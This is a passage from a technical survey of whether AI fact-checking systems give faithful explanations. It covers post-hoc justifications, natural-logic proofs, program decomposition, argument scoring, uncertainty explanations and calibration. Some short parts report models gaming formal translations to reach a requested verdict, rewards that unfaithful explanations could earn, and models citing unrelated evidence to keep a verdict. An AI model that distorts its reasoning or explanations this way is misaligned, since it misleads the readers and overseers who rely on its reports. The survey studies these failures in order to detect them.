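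Because this justification is written after the verdict, it cannot have influenced the verdict. It also need not match the verdict the model would reach without being given a label. Given the same two windmill passages and the label "supported", a capable model could write a plausible paragraph about badly placed windmills that never generate as much energy as was used to build them.

*Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the explanations GPT-3.5-Turbo writes are faithful, meaning that the evidence supports them. It uses PolitiHop, a set of political claims that each require several pieces of evidence.

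They sorted the errors into nine types and illustrated them with a claim that the comedian Jeff Foxworthy wrote a list of jokes about a nation "run by idiots". According to the evidence, web forums credited the list to Fritz Edmunds. Six types cover errors about entities, events and noun phrases, each of which can be intrinsic (the text garbles something in the evidence, as in "Fritz Foxworthy") or extrinsic (the text adds something new, such as Elon Musk as the author). The other three are gaps in the reasoning, conclusions that go beyond the evidence, and evidence with no bearing on the claim.

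A human check found at least one error in 16 of 20 justifications. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering raised this to 19 of 20. Having one model criticise and revise its own text did not help, because vague or mistaken criticism led to bad revisions.

Kim and colleagues therefore set several instances of the model to work on each text:

1. One instance writes a justification.
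2. Two "debaters" look for errors in it. One has the list of nine types and the other does not, so that each may catch what the other misses.
3. Each debater reads the other's criticism and revises its own.
4. A "judge" decides whether the two now agree. If not, they go another round, up to a fixed limit.
5. A "refiner" rewrites the justification using both sets of criticism.

The debate cut the number of errors from 25 to 17, but 14 of the 20 texts still had errors, down from 16. The debate also revises only the text of the justification. If the system had reached its verdict through a shortcut, a successful debate would make the justification better grounded without removing the shortcut, which would then be harder to suspect.

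Kim and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo score how well each text matched the evidence. It gave every method an average between 4.7 and 5.0 out of 5, including those whose texts people had mostly rejected, so a developer who relied on these scores would have largely missed the problem. The correlation between its scores and the human judgments (Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none) was highest, at 0.15, when it scored sentence by sentence with the list of error types. It was 0.008 when it scored whole texts without the list.

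### Newer checks on grounding

Models trained for this kind of check now do much better. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 8 billion parameters that decides whether a document supports a statement and explains its decision. "Faithfulness" again means grounding. Such a checker would have to catch errors as small as the overstated confirmation in the windmill justification.

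Si and colleagues first trained FaithLens on examples written by a larger model, keeping only those that had the correct label and an explanation that made a smaller model more confident in that label. They then trained it further by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. FaithLens earned one point for correct formatting, one for the right label, and one if its explanation led an untrained 8-billion-parameter model to the right label.

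FaithLens's labels had an average macro-F1 of 86.4 across 12 test sets. GPT-5.2, the best general model in the comparison, scored 86.1 and cost about 150 times as much to run. The model FaithLens started from scored 56.3. Si and colleagues evaluated the explanations mostly with scores from GPT-4.1, and only where the label was correct, so the doubts about model judges apply again. In a smaller comparison on 120 samples, people found FaithLens's explanations more informative than GPT-4o's in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%, but somewhat less readable overall.

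FaithLens writes its explanation before its label, so the explanation can influence the decision. However, the reward depends on whether the explanation leads another model to the right answer. An explanation that simply states the answer might earn the reward, as might a sound argument that played no part in FaithLens's own decision.

*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026), which includes a contest in writing full fact-checking articles, also scores citations. Citation correctness measures whether the cited document entails the sentence that cites it. Citation completeness is the share of the supplied evidence that the text cites correctly. Unlike ROUGE, both measures depend on the evidence. But completeness rewards a writer for using all the supplied evidence, even if some of it is irrelevant to the claim. The contest also supplies the verdict.

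Recent models still sometimes write unsupported justifications. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B 84 false health claims, each misrepresenting a real study. They split the explanations that came with correct verdicts into lines of reasoning, each leading from the study's findings to a particular fallacy in the claim. Only 10 to 19% of these lines matched the reasoning of the expert who had reviewed the claim, but most of the others were still acceptable. Between 6 and 9% of all lines contained something the study did not support, and 13 to 20% failed for that reason or because they were not fully relevant or sufficient.

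This figure is not comparable with the 16 faulty texts out of 20, because a single line of reasoning has fewer chances to go wrong than a whole text, and because Ghafoor and colleagues left out the explanations of wrong verdicts. Their first check had also flagged 18 to 40% of the lines as unsupported. One author, who knew which model had written each line, then reread the flagged lines and cleared most of them. The same three models that wrote the explanations also judged their relevance and sufficiency.

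GPT-5 called 75% of the claims incorrect when given the full study and detailed instructions, and 85% when given no study. The other two models showed the same pattern. The models may have remembered the published reviews, or they may lean towards "incorrect" when a health claim sounds dubious. The dataset cannot distinguish between these explanations because all its claims are false. In either case, a justification that quotes the study accurately may accompany a verdict that the model would have given without the study.

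Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, test whether a model relies on the evidence it cites. They ask the model for a verdict and the sentences that support it, delete those sentences, and ask again, for several rounds. A model that relied on its citations should soon switch to "not enough information". Models without special training often kept their verdict instead and cited an unrelated sentence or none. Other good evidence may justify repeating a verdict once, but this explanation becomes less plausible with each round.

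### Feeding highlights into the text

Better grounding, then, does not connect a justification to the model's decision. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, try to make that connection by building highlights into the text generator. Their method, G-Tex, has four steps:

1. Train a network to predict labels only.
2. Use its attention weights to find the words, word pairs or span pairs that mattered most to each prediction.
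3. Turn these into a graph in which every input word is a point and lines join the highlighted words.
4. Insert an extra layer that follows this graph, and train the enlarged network to write a label and then an explanation.

In the extra layer, the numbers that represent a word mix with those of the words joined to it:

new numbers for word v = σ( W · [ numbers for v, average over v's neighbours ] )

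W is a set of weights learned in training, and σ is a non-linear function. Highlighted words thus exchange information directly before the network generates any text, which should make the explanation more likely to mention them.

Yuan and colleagues do mean faithfulness to the model's process. Their test inserts a random adjective into the input. If the label changes, the adjective must have mattered, so the new explanation should mention it. With an ordinary T5 network on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, 17.7% of all inputs had some inserted word that changed the label but did not appear in the explanation. With G-Tex and span pairs, the figure was 10.1%. Appending just a list of the same important words to the input lowered it to 13.2%, so the graph accounts for less than half of the gain.

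The largest improvement came on ComVE, where a model decides which of two statements goes against common sense. The failure rate of another network, BART, fell by 12.18 percentage points, from 70.5% to 58.3%. For T5 on the same task, highlighting single words helped, but highlighting span pairs raised the failure rate from 69.0% to 76.4%. The best kind of highlight depends on the task, and a developer would have to find it by trial.

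The method remains a proposal for fact-checking, since Yuan and colleagues did not test it on fact-checking data. It is also hard to adapt to decoder-only networks, the design behind most current large language models. The highlights come from the network in step 1, but the final label comes from the retrained network in step 4, which may have learned to decide differently. The link is also only as reliable as the attention weights behind it, which may not accurately show what a model used.

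## Computing the verdict from steps a reader can inspect

G-Tex lets highlights shape the text of an explanation, but a network still chooses the label. Other designs take that choice away from the network. It writes only the explanation, and a fixed procedure, simple enough to carry out by hand, computes the verdict from it:

y = g(z)

As before, y is the verdict, z is the explanation and g is the fixed procedure. The claim and evidence can affect the verdict only through z, so a reader who has z can recompute the verdict and find the step that decided it. In the systems below, z is a proof, a short program or a set of weighted arguments.

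### A proof made of phrase pairs

*ProoFVer* (Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos, 2021) uses natural logic, a method of inference that works on ordinary phrases instead of translating sentences into formulas. A network goes through the claim from left to right, pairs each phrase with a phrase from the evidence, and labels the pair with one of six relations. In the definitions of these relations, C is the set of things the claim phrase applies to, and E is the set of things the evidence phrase applies to.

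| Relation | Definition | Claim phrase / evidence phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | E = C | "was born" / "born" |
| Forward entailment | E lies within C | "a soccer team" / "a professional football club" |
| Reverse entailment | C lies within E | "a novel" / "a book" |
| Negation | no overlap, and together they cover everything | "a short story" / "not a short story" |
| Alternation | no overlap, but they leave something out | "a short story" / "a novel" |
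| Independence | anything else | "feeds visitors" / "attracts visitors" |

A finite automaton, a small chart of states with arrows between them, then reads the relations in order, starting at "supported". Equivalence and forward entailment leave it there, since evidence more specific than the claim still supports the claim. Negation or alternation moves it to "refuted". Reverse entailment or independence moves it to "not enough info", which it can never leave. From "refuted", a second negation leads back to "supported", but a second alternation leads to "not enough info", because two things that both differ from a third may or may not be the same.

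Krishna and colleagues illustrate the method with a claim that calls a novel a short story. Suppose the claim is "The Trial is a short story by Kafka" and the evidence is "The Trial is a novel by Franz Kafka":

1. "The Trial" / "The Trial" is an equivalence, so the state remains "supported".
2. "is a short story" / "is a novel" is an alternation, so the state becomes "refuted".
3. "by Kafka" / "by Franz Kafka" is an equivalence, so the state remains "refuted", which is the verdict.

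The software forces the network to copy the whole claim in order and to take evidence phrases only from the retrieved sentences. The proof therefore can't omit part of the claim or contain made-up evidence.

This transparency did not reduce accuracy on FEVER. ProoFVer labelled 79.25% of the test claims correctly, while KGAT and CorefBERT, two conventional networks that received sentences from the same search component, reached 74.07% and 75.96%. Its lead over a stronger system with a better search component was much smaller (79.47% against 79.16%), but ProoFVer still had the highest label accuracy on the public leaderboard at the time. It also beat KGAT and CorefBERT on a balanced test set that penalises guessing from the claim's wording. Superfluous evidence changed its verdict on 6.21% of claims, about half the rate for KGAT.

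The proofs also helped people predict ProoFVer's verdicts. Fifteen researchers who did not know how the automaton worked predicted correctly 81.67% of the time from the proofs and 69.44% of the time from the retrieved sentences. But the proofs made almost no difference for "not enough info" verdicts.

Some of ProoFVer's mistakes are easy to find in its proofs. Given the claim that the song "Hot Right Now" is mistakenly attributed to DJ Fresh, it paired "is mistakenly attributed" with "is a single by", wrongly labelled the pair a forward entailment, and returned "supported". For a claim that the series *Psych* is neither a drama nor a comedy, the network marked two negations, one for "neither" and one for "nor", and the automaton treated them as cancelling out. Each label in this second proof looks reasonable, but the method combines them incorrectly. Natural logic also cannot handle date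 ranges or arithmetic, which many real claims require.

ProoFVer needs about 145,000 training proofs. *QA-NatVer* (Aly, Strong and Vlachos, 2023) can be trained on 32 annotated claims because it turns each relation into a yes-or-no question for a language model, such as whether "was born" is a paraphrase of "Born". It also tries several ways of dividing up the claim. For example, "was incapable of writing" conflicts with "She also wrote four books", but if the phrase is split in two, neither half can be usefully compared with that evidence. QA-NatVer labelled 64.0% of FEVER's development claims correctly, or 70.3% with a stronger language model. Trained on the same 32 claims, T-Few, which predicts the label directly, reached 59.4%, and ProoFVer reached 36.2%.

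Strong, Aly and Vlachos (2024), in *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models*, used no training proofs. Their system, Zero-NatVer, writes proofs with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and they compared its verdicts with those the same model gave when asked directly. Writing a proof raised accuracy on scientific claims (from 57.0% to 58.3%) and on claims that require several Wikipedia pages (from 57.0% to 60.3%), but lowered it on climate claims (from 58.6% to 51.1%) and on PUBHEALTH's health claims (from 78.2% to 70.0%). Strong and colleagues suspect that the direct answers benefit from test claims that Llama 3 saw in training. If they are right, the true loss of accuracy from writing proofs is smaller, but nobody has measured by how much.

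### Programs that divide a claim into smaller checks

A phrase-by-phrase proof works best when the evidence resembles the claim. It is awkward for a claim such as "Both James Cameron and the director of the film Interstellar were born in Canada", which requires a fact that the claim does not mention. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-Checking Complex Claims with Program-Guided Reasoning*, have a language model write a short program for such claims. Their system, ProgramFC, handles this one as follows:

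1. Verify "James Cameron was born in Canada".
2. Ask "Who is the director of the film Interstellar?" and store the answer, Christopher Nolan.
3. Verify "Christopher Nolan was born in Canada".
4. Return "true" if steps 1 and 3 are both true, and "false" otherwise.

Codex, a language model trained on computer code, writes the program after seeing 20 examples. An interpreter runs it line by line and passes each question or small claim to a second language model, FLAN-T5. Because Codex may divide a claim badly, the system generates five programs and takes a majority vote over their verdicts.

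Pan and colleagues tested ProgramFC on HOVER, where checking a claim requires two, three or four linked facts from Wikipedia, and on part of another Wikipedia dataset, FEVEROUS. They gave every system 20 examples from the dataset being tested. ProgramFC came first in seven of eight comparisons, and its lead over models that judged each claim in a single step grew with the number of facts required. With the right evidence supplied, its macro-F1 on four-fact claims was 66.8, while two of those single-step models, Codex and FLAN-T5, scored 63.5 and 58.1. On two-fact claims it scored 75.7, below the 77.2 of DeBERTaV3-NLI, a network already trained on 885,242 labelled examples.

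Dividing the check into steps helps the search as well as the reasoning. A search for the claim's words may miss the page on Christopher Nolan, because his name appears only after step 2 has run. On four-fact claims, searching at each step improved recall (the share of relevant passages found) by 37.1%. The stepwise method takes four to five times as much computing time as a direct answer from FLAN-T5.

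A program also lets a developer see which part of the system failed. Pan and colleagues had people examine 300 claims with wrong verdicts. For two-fact claims, the program was faulty in 29% of cases, and in the rest it was sound but FLAN-T5 got a step wrong. For four-fact claims, the program was faulty in 77% of cases. One claim stated that Emery, a ghost town, is near the city that lies close to the Ohio Turnpike. Codex wrote one step to find the city near Emery and another to check whether that city was near the one by the turnpike, although the claim was about Emery's location. A reader can spot this error by comparing the program with the claim, without knowing anything about Ohio.

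The vote makes the explanation less complete. If three programs return "false" and two return "true", showing only one winning program hides that two other ways of dividing the claim gave the opposite result. A complete explanation would have to show all five programs, which is a lot to read for an average gain of 1.5%.

Dividing a claim can also change its meaning. In *SoK*, a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) found no criterion in the 121 works they reviewed for when a set of smaller claims is true under exactly the same conditions as the original. They also point out that a logically sound claim can still mislead, because readers infer more than it states. A division that preserves the literal truth may lose that implication. The survey found mixed evidence on whether decomposition improves accuracy, because each additional step may introduce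 an error.

For the windmill claim, a program would have to check either "Some windmills never repay the energy spent on building them" or "Windmills in general never repay it". The program cannot determine which reading is fair, but the reader would see which one it checked, information the prose justification left out.

The steps needed to check most of Pan and colleagues' test claims are explicit in the wording. They are implicit in a claim like "Aristotle couldn't have used a laptop", where a checker has to think of comparing when Aristotle lived with when the laptop was invented. In preliminary experiments, Codex struggled to write correct programs for such claims.

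### Arguments with strengths

Some claims are hard to divide because there are arguments both for and against them. In *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) have a language model write one argument for the claim (a supporter) and one against it (an attacker). The model then gives each argument a strength between 0 and 1. In a deeper version, each argument has its own supporter and attacker.

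A formula called DF-QuAD combines the strengths. It first merges all supporters into one number and all attackers into another:

s = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

a = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…

Two supporters with strengths 0.8 and 0.5, for example, merge into 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If a side has no arguments, its number is 0. The formula then moves the claim from its starting score v towards 1 or 0, depending on which side is stronger:

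- if s > a, final strength = v + (1 − v)(s − a)
- if a ≥ s, final strength = v − v(a − s)

The system returns "true" if the final strength is above 0.5. For example, a claim might start at 0.5 and have one supporter at 0.8 and one attacker at 0.6. The supporter is stronger, so the final strength rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.6, and the verdict is "true".

Suppose a user reads the supporting argument, notices that it relies on a discredited study, and lowers its strength to 0.3. The attacking argument is now stronger, so the final strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35, and the verdict changes to "false". Freedman and colleagues call this property contestability, meaning that a user can dispute a particular part of the reasoning and the correction affects the verdict in a predictable way. Telling an ordinary chatbot that its argument is weak offers no such assurance, because its answer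 may stay the same or change for some other reason.

The paper proves two guarantees for DF-QuAD. Raising the strength of an argument that favours the claim never lowers the claim's final strength, and neither does adding such an argument. Likewise, strengthening or adding an argument against the claim never raises the claim's final strength. An argument that attacks one of the claim's attackers counts as favouring the claim. In one example, the system wrongly judged a claim false because of an attacking argument with a strength of 0.9. A user saw that the argument was fallacious and reduced its strength to 0.5, which produced the correct verdict.

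The guarantees cover only the direction of the change, so a mistaken or dishonest user can overturn a correct verdict just as easily as fix a wrong one. They also don't ensure that a justified correction is large enough to change the verdict. In the worked example the claim started at a neutral 0.5, but Freedman and colleagues also tested a version in which the starting value is the model's own rating of the claim. If the model rated the claim 0.9, the same correction to the supporter would leave a final strength of 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.63, and the verdict would still be "true". The user could also override the 0.9, but the model gives no argument for it that the user could dispute.

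That rating matters a great deal for accuracy. Freedman and colleagues tested several language models on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true, adapted from questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulClaim), questions that need several steps (StrategyClaim) and medical exams (MedClaim). These are the results for GPT-4o mini with one supporter and one attacker:

| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
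|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, then an answer | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Arguments, claim starts at 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Arguments, model also rates the claim | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that their method performs about as well as the alternatives, but this is true only of the version in the last row, where the model also rates the claim. When the verdict depends on the arguments alone, accuracy is 4 to 12 points lower than with a direct answer. The pattern is the same for the larger GPT-4o on MedClaim, where accuracy is 0.85 with a direct answer, 0.74 with arguments alone and 0.83 when the model also rates the claim.

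Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* that the verdict depends heavily on the argument scores. They kept the design and changed only how it scores arguments. With GPT-4o mini and a neutral start on TruthfulClaim, accuracy was 0.75 when the model stated its confidence in each argument. It was 0.51, no better than guessing, when the score came from how much several generated versions of the argument differed. Across all 36 combinations of model, dataset and setting, no method was significantly better than asking the model for its confidence.

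*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) has three small language models write arguments, merges these into one structure, and uses GPT-4o mini to score them. Having GPT-4o mini also rate the claim itself raised accuracy by 13 points on average. The full system slightly outperformed GPT-4o mini's own answers on TruthfulClaim (0.84 against 0.80), roughly matched them on StrategyClaim, and did worse on MedClaim. The arguments may therefore add some accuracy, but much of it comes from GPT-4o mini's rating of the claim. A further successor, *ArgLLM-App* (2026), makes the approach available as an interactive system.

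Another limitation is that the arguments come from the model's parametric knowledge, not from retrieved documents. So a user who wants to know whether the supporting argument deserves a score of 0.8 or 0.3 has to look for evidence elsewhere.

### What "faithful by construction" covers

Krishna and colleagues describe ProoFVer as "faithful by construction" because the sequence of relations alone determines the verdict, and Kekatos and colleagues agree. Freedman and colleagues make the same case for their own method by comparing it to a decision tree, whose explicit if-then rules are necessarily a faithful explanation of what the tree computes.

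All of this holds for g, the fixed procedure, but most of the difficult work happens earlier, in the network that writes z. That network outputs that a novel is not a short story, that Nolan directed *Interstellar*, or that an argument deserves 0.8, and its weights are as unreadable as those of any other neural fact-checker. The comparison with a decision tree is weakest here, because a tree that predicts heart disease takes measured inputs such as age and blood pressure, while the automaton and DF-QuAD take a network's predictions.

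A network can therefore rely on a shortcut and still write a correct proof. If a proof-writing network refuted any claim with "never" in it, as in the Harrow Street bridge example, it would label "has never closed" a negation of whatever phrase it found in the evidence. Given an article about a football club, it might pair "has never closed" with "won the cup in 2009", and a reader would see the error at once. Given the engineering log, it would pair it with "closed for eleven weeks", and a reader inspecting the proof would not detect the shortcut because every step would be correct.

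ProoFVer had some opportunity to learn such habits in training. Nobody had written proofs for FEVER's training claims, so Krishna and colleagues used software to generate the proofs ProoFVer learned from. The software paired up phrases, looked up relations in databases such as WordNet, and discarded any sequence of relations that did not lead to the correct verdict. For 94% of claims this left two candidates, and Krishna and colleagues chose between them using records of how FEVER's annotators had altered each claim.

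Aly and colleagues later had people check 114 relations from the proofs of 20 claims. QA-NatVer's relations were correct 87.8% of the time and ProoFVer's 63.4%, even though the fully trained ProoFVer gets more verdicts right. ProoFVer assigned a wrong relation to 16.3% of pairs in which the two phrases were identical, usually by marking them as independent. A single such mark makes the verdict "not enough info". Aly and colleagues suspect that ProoFVer learned shortcuts to the right verdict from its noisy training proofs.

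One of Krishna and colleagues' results is evidence that the proofs do more than restate a verdict the network has already reached. When they picked arbitrarily among the candidate proofs that led to the correct verdict, accuracy on the development set fell to 58%, from 80% with better-chosen proofs. If the network needed only some sequence of relations to encode its verdict, the arbitrary proofs should have worked nearly as well. However, arbitrary proofs are less regular and so harder to learn, which could explain part of the drop.

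In the later natural-logic systems, the automaton still computes the verdict from the proof alone, but the language model's assessment of the whole claim also influences which proof the reader sees. QA-NatVer ranks its candidate proofs partly by the probability the language model assigns to each resulting verdict, given the full claim and evidence. Without that score, accuracy falls from 64.0% to 60.3%. Zero-NatVer's model writes free-text comments while it pairs phrases, and software searches them for signs of support or refutation to decide which relations to consider. The comments do not appear in the proof. Without the signals taken from them, accuracy falls by 6.8 points on average, and from 70.0% to 55.2% on PUBHEALTH.

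Similarly, a program may not describe what the system does. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020) examined networks assembled from modules with names such as "find" and "relocate". Developers trained the modules only on the final answer, so nothing guaranteed that each one performed the operation in its name. ProgramFC is less exposed to this problem because its developers did not train FLAN-T5 on the final verdicts. But its "verify" step is itself an opaque fact-checker for a smaller claim. FLAN-T5 might confirm that James Cameron was born in Canada based on its training data rather than the passage it received.

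Defenders can reply that they never promised to explain what happens inside the language model. Ng and colleagues write that the prediction is "faithful to the generated arguments", which is a claim about only the arguments and the verdict. Defenders can add that the origin of a step matters less than whether it is correct, just as mathematicians accept a valid proof without asking how its author thought of it.

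This is a good reply for a reader who cares about one claim, but not for someone who has to rely on the system for many more. Because the steps are separate, though, an auditor can estimate how often the reasoning is unsound by sampling proofs and counting the wrong relations, as Aly and colleagues did. The auditor could find that a system with very accurate verdicts reaches many of them through unsound reasoning. The guarantee is worth having, but "faithful" describes only the last step of the computation that produced the verdict.

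### Letting software check the steps

Software can check the steps of a proof. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) presents PROOF-R1, a method that trains language models to write logical derivations. A solver tests each conclusion by looking for a contradiction between the premises and the conclusion's negation. A contradiction shows that the conclusion follows from the premises, and only then can later steps build on it. The method improved the accuracy of four models on three logical reasoning benchmarks.

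Those benchmarks supply the premises, whereas a fact-checker has to extract them from evidence written in ordinary language. Kekatos and colleagues warn that software may mistranslate a sentence into logic without anyone noticing. The solver then proves a statement that nobody made, producing a "confidently wrong certificate", which they consider worse than no certificate because it passes scrutiny that a bare verdict would fail. They found no study of how often this happens in fact-checking. The approach looks most promising where translation is easy. VeriFin, a system in their survey, uses a solver to check financial claims against company filings. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the comparison systems accepted between 6 and 92.

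A language model might also distort the translation to reach a particular answer. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tests GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 for this on 303 logic problems. It asks a model to translate a problem and prove the conclusion true, and separately to translate the same problem and prove the conclusion false. If the translations are faithful, at most one proof should succeed. A developer could test the systems in this section the same way, by requesting one proof that the evidence supports the windmill claim and another that the evidence refutes it. If the network produced both, and the proofs did not openly rest on different readings of the claim, the requested verdict would have shaped the proof.

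## Explaining how certain the system is

The system displayed a certainty of 31% beside its verdict on the windmill claim. A figure like this could prompt readers to check a verdict themselves, but only if they know what it measures and the system is wrong more often when the figure is low.

### From probabilities to a percentage

A language model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every word it could write next. To measure certainty about a verdict, software takes the logits of the possible labels and converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

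P(label) = exp(logit of label) / sum of exp(logit) over all labels

Entropy then measures how evenly the labels share the probability:

H = − Σ P(label) × log₂ P(label)

If one label has all the probability, entropy is zero. With two labels, it reaches its maximum of 1 when each has 0.5. Here are two cases:

- "True" at 0.95 and "False" at 0.05: H = 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.322 = 0.29
- "True" at 0.6 and "False" at 0.4: H = 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322 = 0.97

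A figure below 50% looks odd beside a choice between two labels, because the winning label must have at least half the probability. Warren and colleagues also include a third label, "not enough information", in their calculation, but even then the winner must have at least a third. So 31% cannot be the probability of "False". Warren and colleagues derive certainty from entropy, but they do not give the formula that turns entropy into a percentage. A common way to do it is:

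certainty = 1 − H / highest possible entropy

On this scale, the first case above has a certainty of 71% and the second 3%. With two labels, a certainty of 31% would mean the model gave "False" a probability of about 0.82.

With three labels, the highest possible entropy is 1.58 bits, and very different sets of probabilities can produce the same 31% certainty. The model might give "False" 0.73, "True" 0.18 and "not enough information" 0.09, which puts "False" well ahead. Or it might give them 0.50, 0.485 and 0.015, which is almost a tie between "False" and "True".

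The instructions to participants described a score of 1% as very low confidence that the verdict is correct. A reader could easily conclude that a verdict with 31% certainty is probably wrong, even though the model may have strongly favoured it.

### How CLUE explains uncertainty

A percentage also gives no reason for the doubt. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, introduced CLUE, a method that has the model write about what raised or lowered its certainty:

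1. Compute the entropy over the labels "supports", "refutes" and "neutral".
2. Find pairs of spans that link the claim to each passage, and the passages to each other. CLUE scores these pairs with the weights of one attention head, the one in the final layer that matters most to the verdict.
3. Have GPT-4o label each pair "agree", "disagree" or "unrelated".
4. Put the three highest-scoring pairs and their labels into a prompt, and ask the model for a verdict followed by an account of how each pair affects its confidence.
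5. In one version, also steer the model's attention towards those spans while it writes.

Steering changes 100 attention heads. In each, it multiplies the attention on every word outside the chosen spans by 0.01, then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again. If the spans originally received 20% of a head's attention, they now receive 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01), or 96%. Sun and colleagues chose the heads by switching off each one in turn on 300 examples and measuring how much the entropy changed. Steering is already active when the model writes its verdict, so it may change the verdict too.

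Warren and colleagues used CLUE to write a second explanation of the windmill verdict, with three reasons. The first passage opens with "No, a professor didn't say", which contradicts the claim and raises the certainty of "False". The words "never generate" in the same passage match the claim and lower that certainty. The phrase "expended to", which matches "invested in building", also lowers it.

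The second reason treats the fact-checker's quotation of the meme as agreement with it. The third links two phrases that only share a topic. Both reasons might still be faithful to the model, because a network can react to overlapping words. In that case, the explanation has revealed a weakness in the model. But the explanation omits the best reason for doubt, that a badly placed windmill may never generate as much energy as was used to build it.

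The prompt contains the spans but not the entropy score that the model is supposed to explain. CLUE also traces uncertainty only to the claim and evidence. Sun and colleagues acknowledge other causes, such as gaps in the model's knowledge or a conflict between what it learned in training and the evidence. If one of these produced the 31%, CLUE would still return three pairs of spans.

### Tests of CLUE

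Sun and colleagues tested CLUE on 600 claims from DRUID and 600 from HealthVer, a dataset of health claims with extracts from scientific abstracts. As a baseline, they prompted the same model to pick the most influential spans itself.

Their test of faithfulness works like the one for G-Tex, except that it measures how much an inserted adjective or adverb changes the entropy, not whether it changes the label. The score is the correlation between the size of the change and whether the explanation mentions the word, from −1 to 1:

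| Model | Dataset | Baseline | CLUE | CLUE with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | HealthVer | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5 (14B) | DRUID | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| OLMo 2 (13B) | HealthVer | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| OLMo 2 (13B) | DRUID | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | HealthVer | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | DRUID | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

CLUE beat the baseline every time, and the baseline's explanations tended to mention the words that mattered less. But CLUE's scores are low, since even a correlation of 0.102 accounts for only about 1% of the variation. A reasoning model of similar size, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, reached 0.18 on HealthVer with steering, although it already scored 0.12 with the baseline prompt.

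The test also ignores direction. CLUE's explanations describe phrases as raising or lowering certainty, but the test uses only the size of the change in entropy, so an explanation could get every direction wrong and receive the same score. An explanation that Sun reprints from the reader experiment shows that this is a real risk. The claim was that a satanic-themed hotel is opening in Texas, and the evidence revealed that the pictures of it came from an AI art platform. According to the explanation, this evidence made the system less certain that the claim was false, when it should have made the system more certain.

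Some errors come from the earlier steps. Sun and colleagues inspected 150 span pairs from HealthVer and found that 35 had an incomplete or vague span, such as "D" instead of "vitamin D". GPT-4o mislabelled 21 pairs, and 13 of those mistakes reached the explanations. With the three models in the table, the explanations mentioned at most 44% of the span pairs CLUE supplied, on average. However, a separate language model judged that CLUE's explanations entailed the model's verdict more often than the baseline's did (61 to 85% against 53 to 74%).

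Twelve people then ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims, one from the baseline and one from each version of CLUE. Sun and colleagues report that a CLUE explanation came first for helpfulness 73% of the time and for overall quality 68% of the time. However, random rankings would put one of CLUE's two explanations first about 67% of the time. The average ranks for overall quality were also close, at 1.97 for the baseline and 1.91 and 1.93 for the two versions of CLUE (lower is better). Agreement between the raters was mostly near zero. The study is weak evidence that people prefer CLUE's explanations, and it did not test whether the explanations lead to better decisions, which Warren and colleagues later examined.

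### Whether the certainty matches the accuracy

A faithful explanation of a model's certainty can still mislead if that certainty is a poor guide to accuracy. In Warren and colleagues' materials, the model wrongly labelled the claim that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics "True" with 73% certainty, although the first passage states that not all tea bags contain plastic. Its verdict on a claim about a windmill was right, with only 31% certainty. These examples do not show how often certainty is misleading, because Warren and colleagues deliberately chose a balance of right and wrong verdicts.

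A system is calibrated if its confidence, meaning its stated probability of being right, matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. A percentage based on entropy is a different measure. When a calibrated model gives "False" a probability of 0.82, it is right about 82% of the time on such claims, so displaying an entropy-based figure of 31% would make it look far less reliable than it is.

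The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort the verdicts into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = Σ over groups of (share of verdicts in group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a system gives 60 verdicts with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. If 48 verdicts in the first group and 24 in the second are correct, the accuracies are 80% and 60%, and the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

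A system can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't help a reader spot mistakes. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a system that is right 80% of the time and states 80% confidence for every answer, right or wrong, has a calibration error of zero. Researchers therefore also use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). This system's Brier score is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, while a system that was always right and fully confident would score 0.

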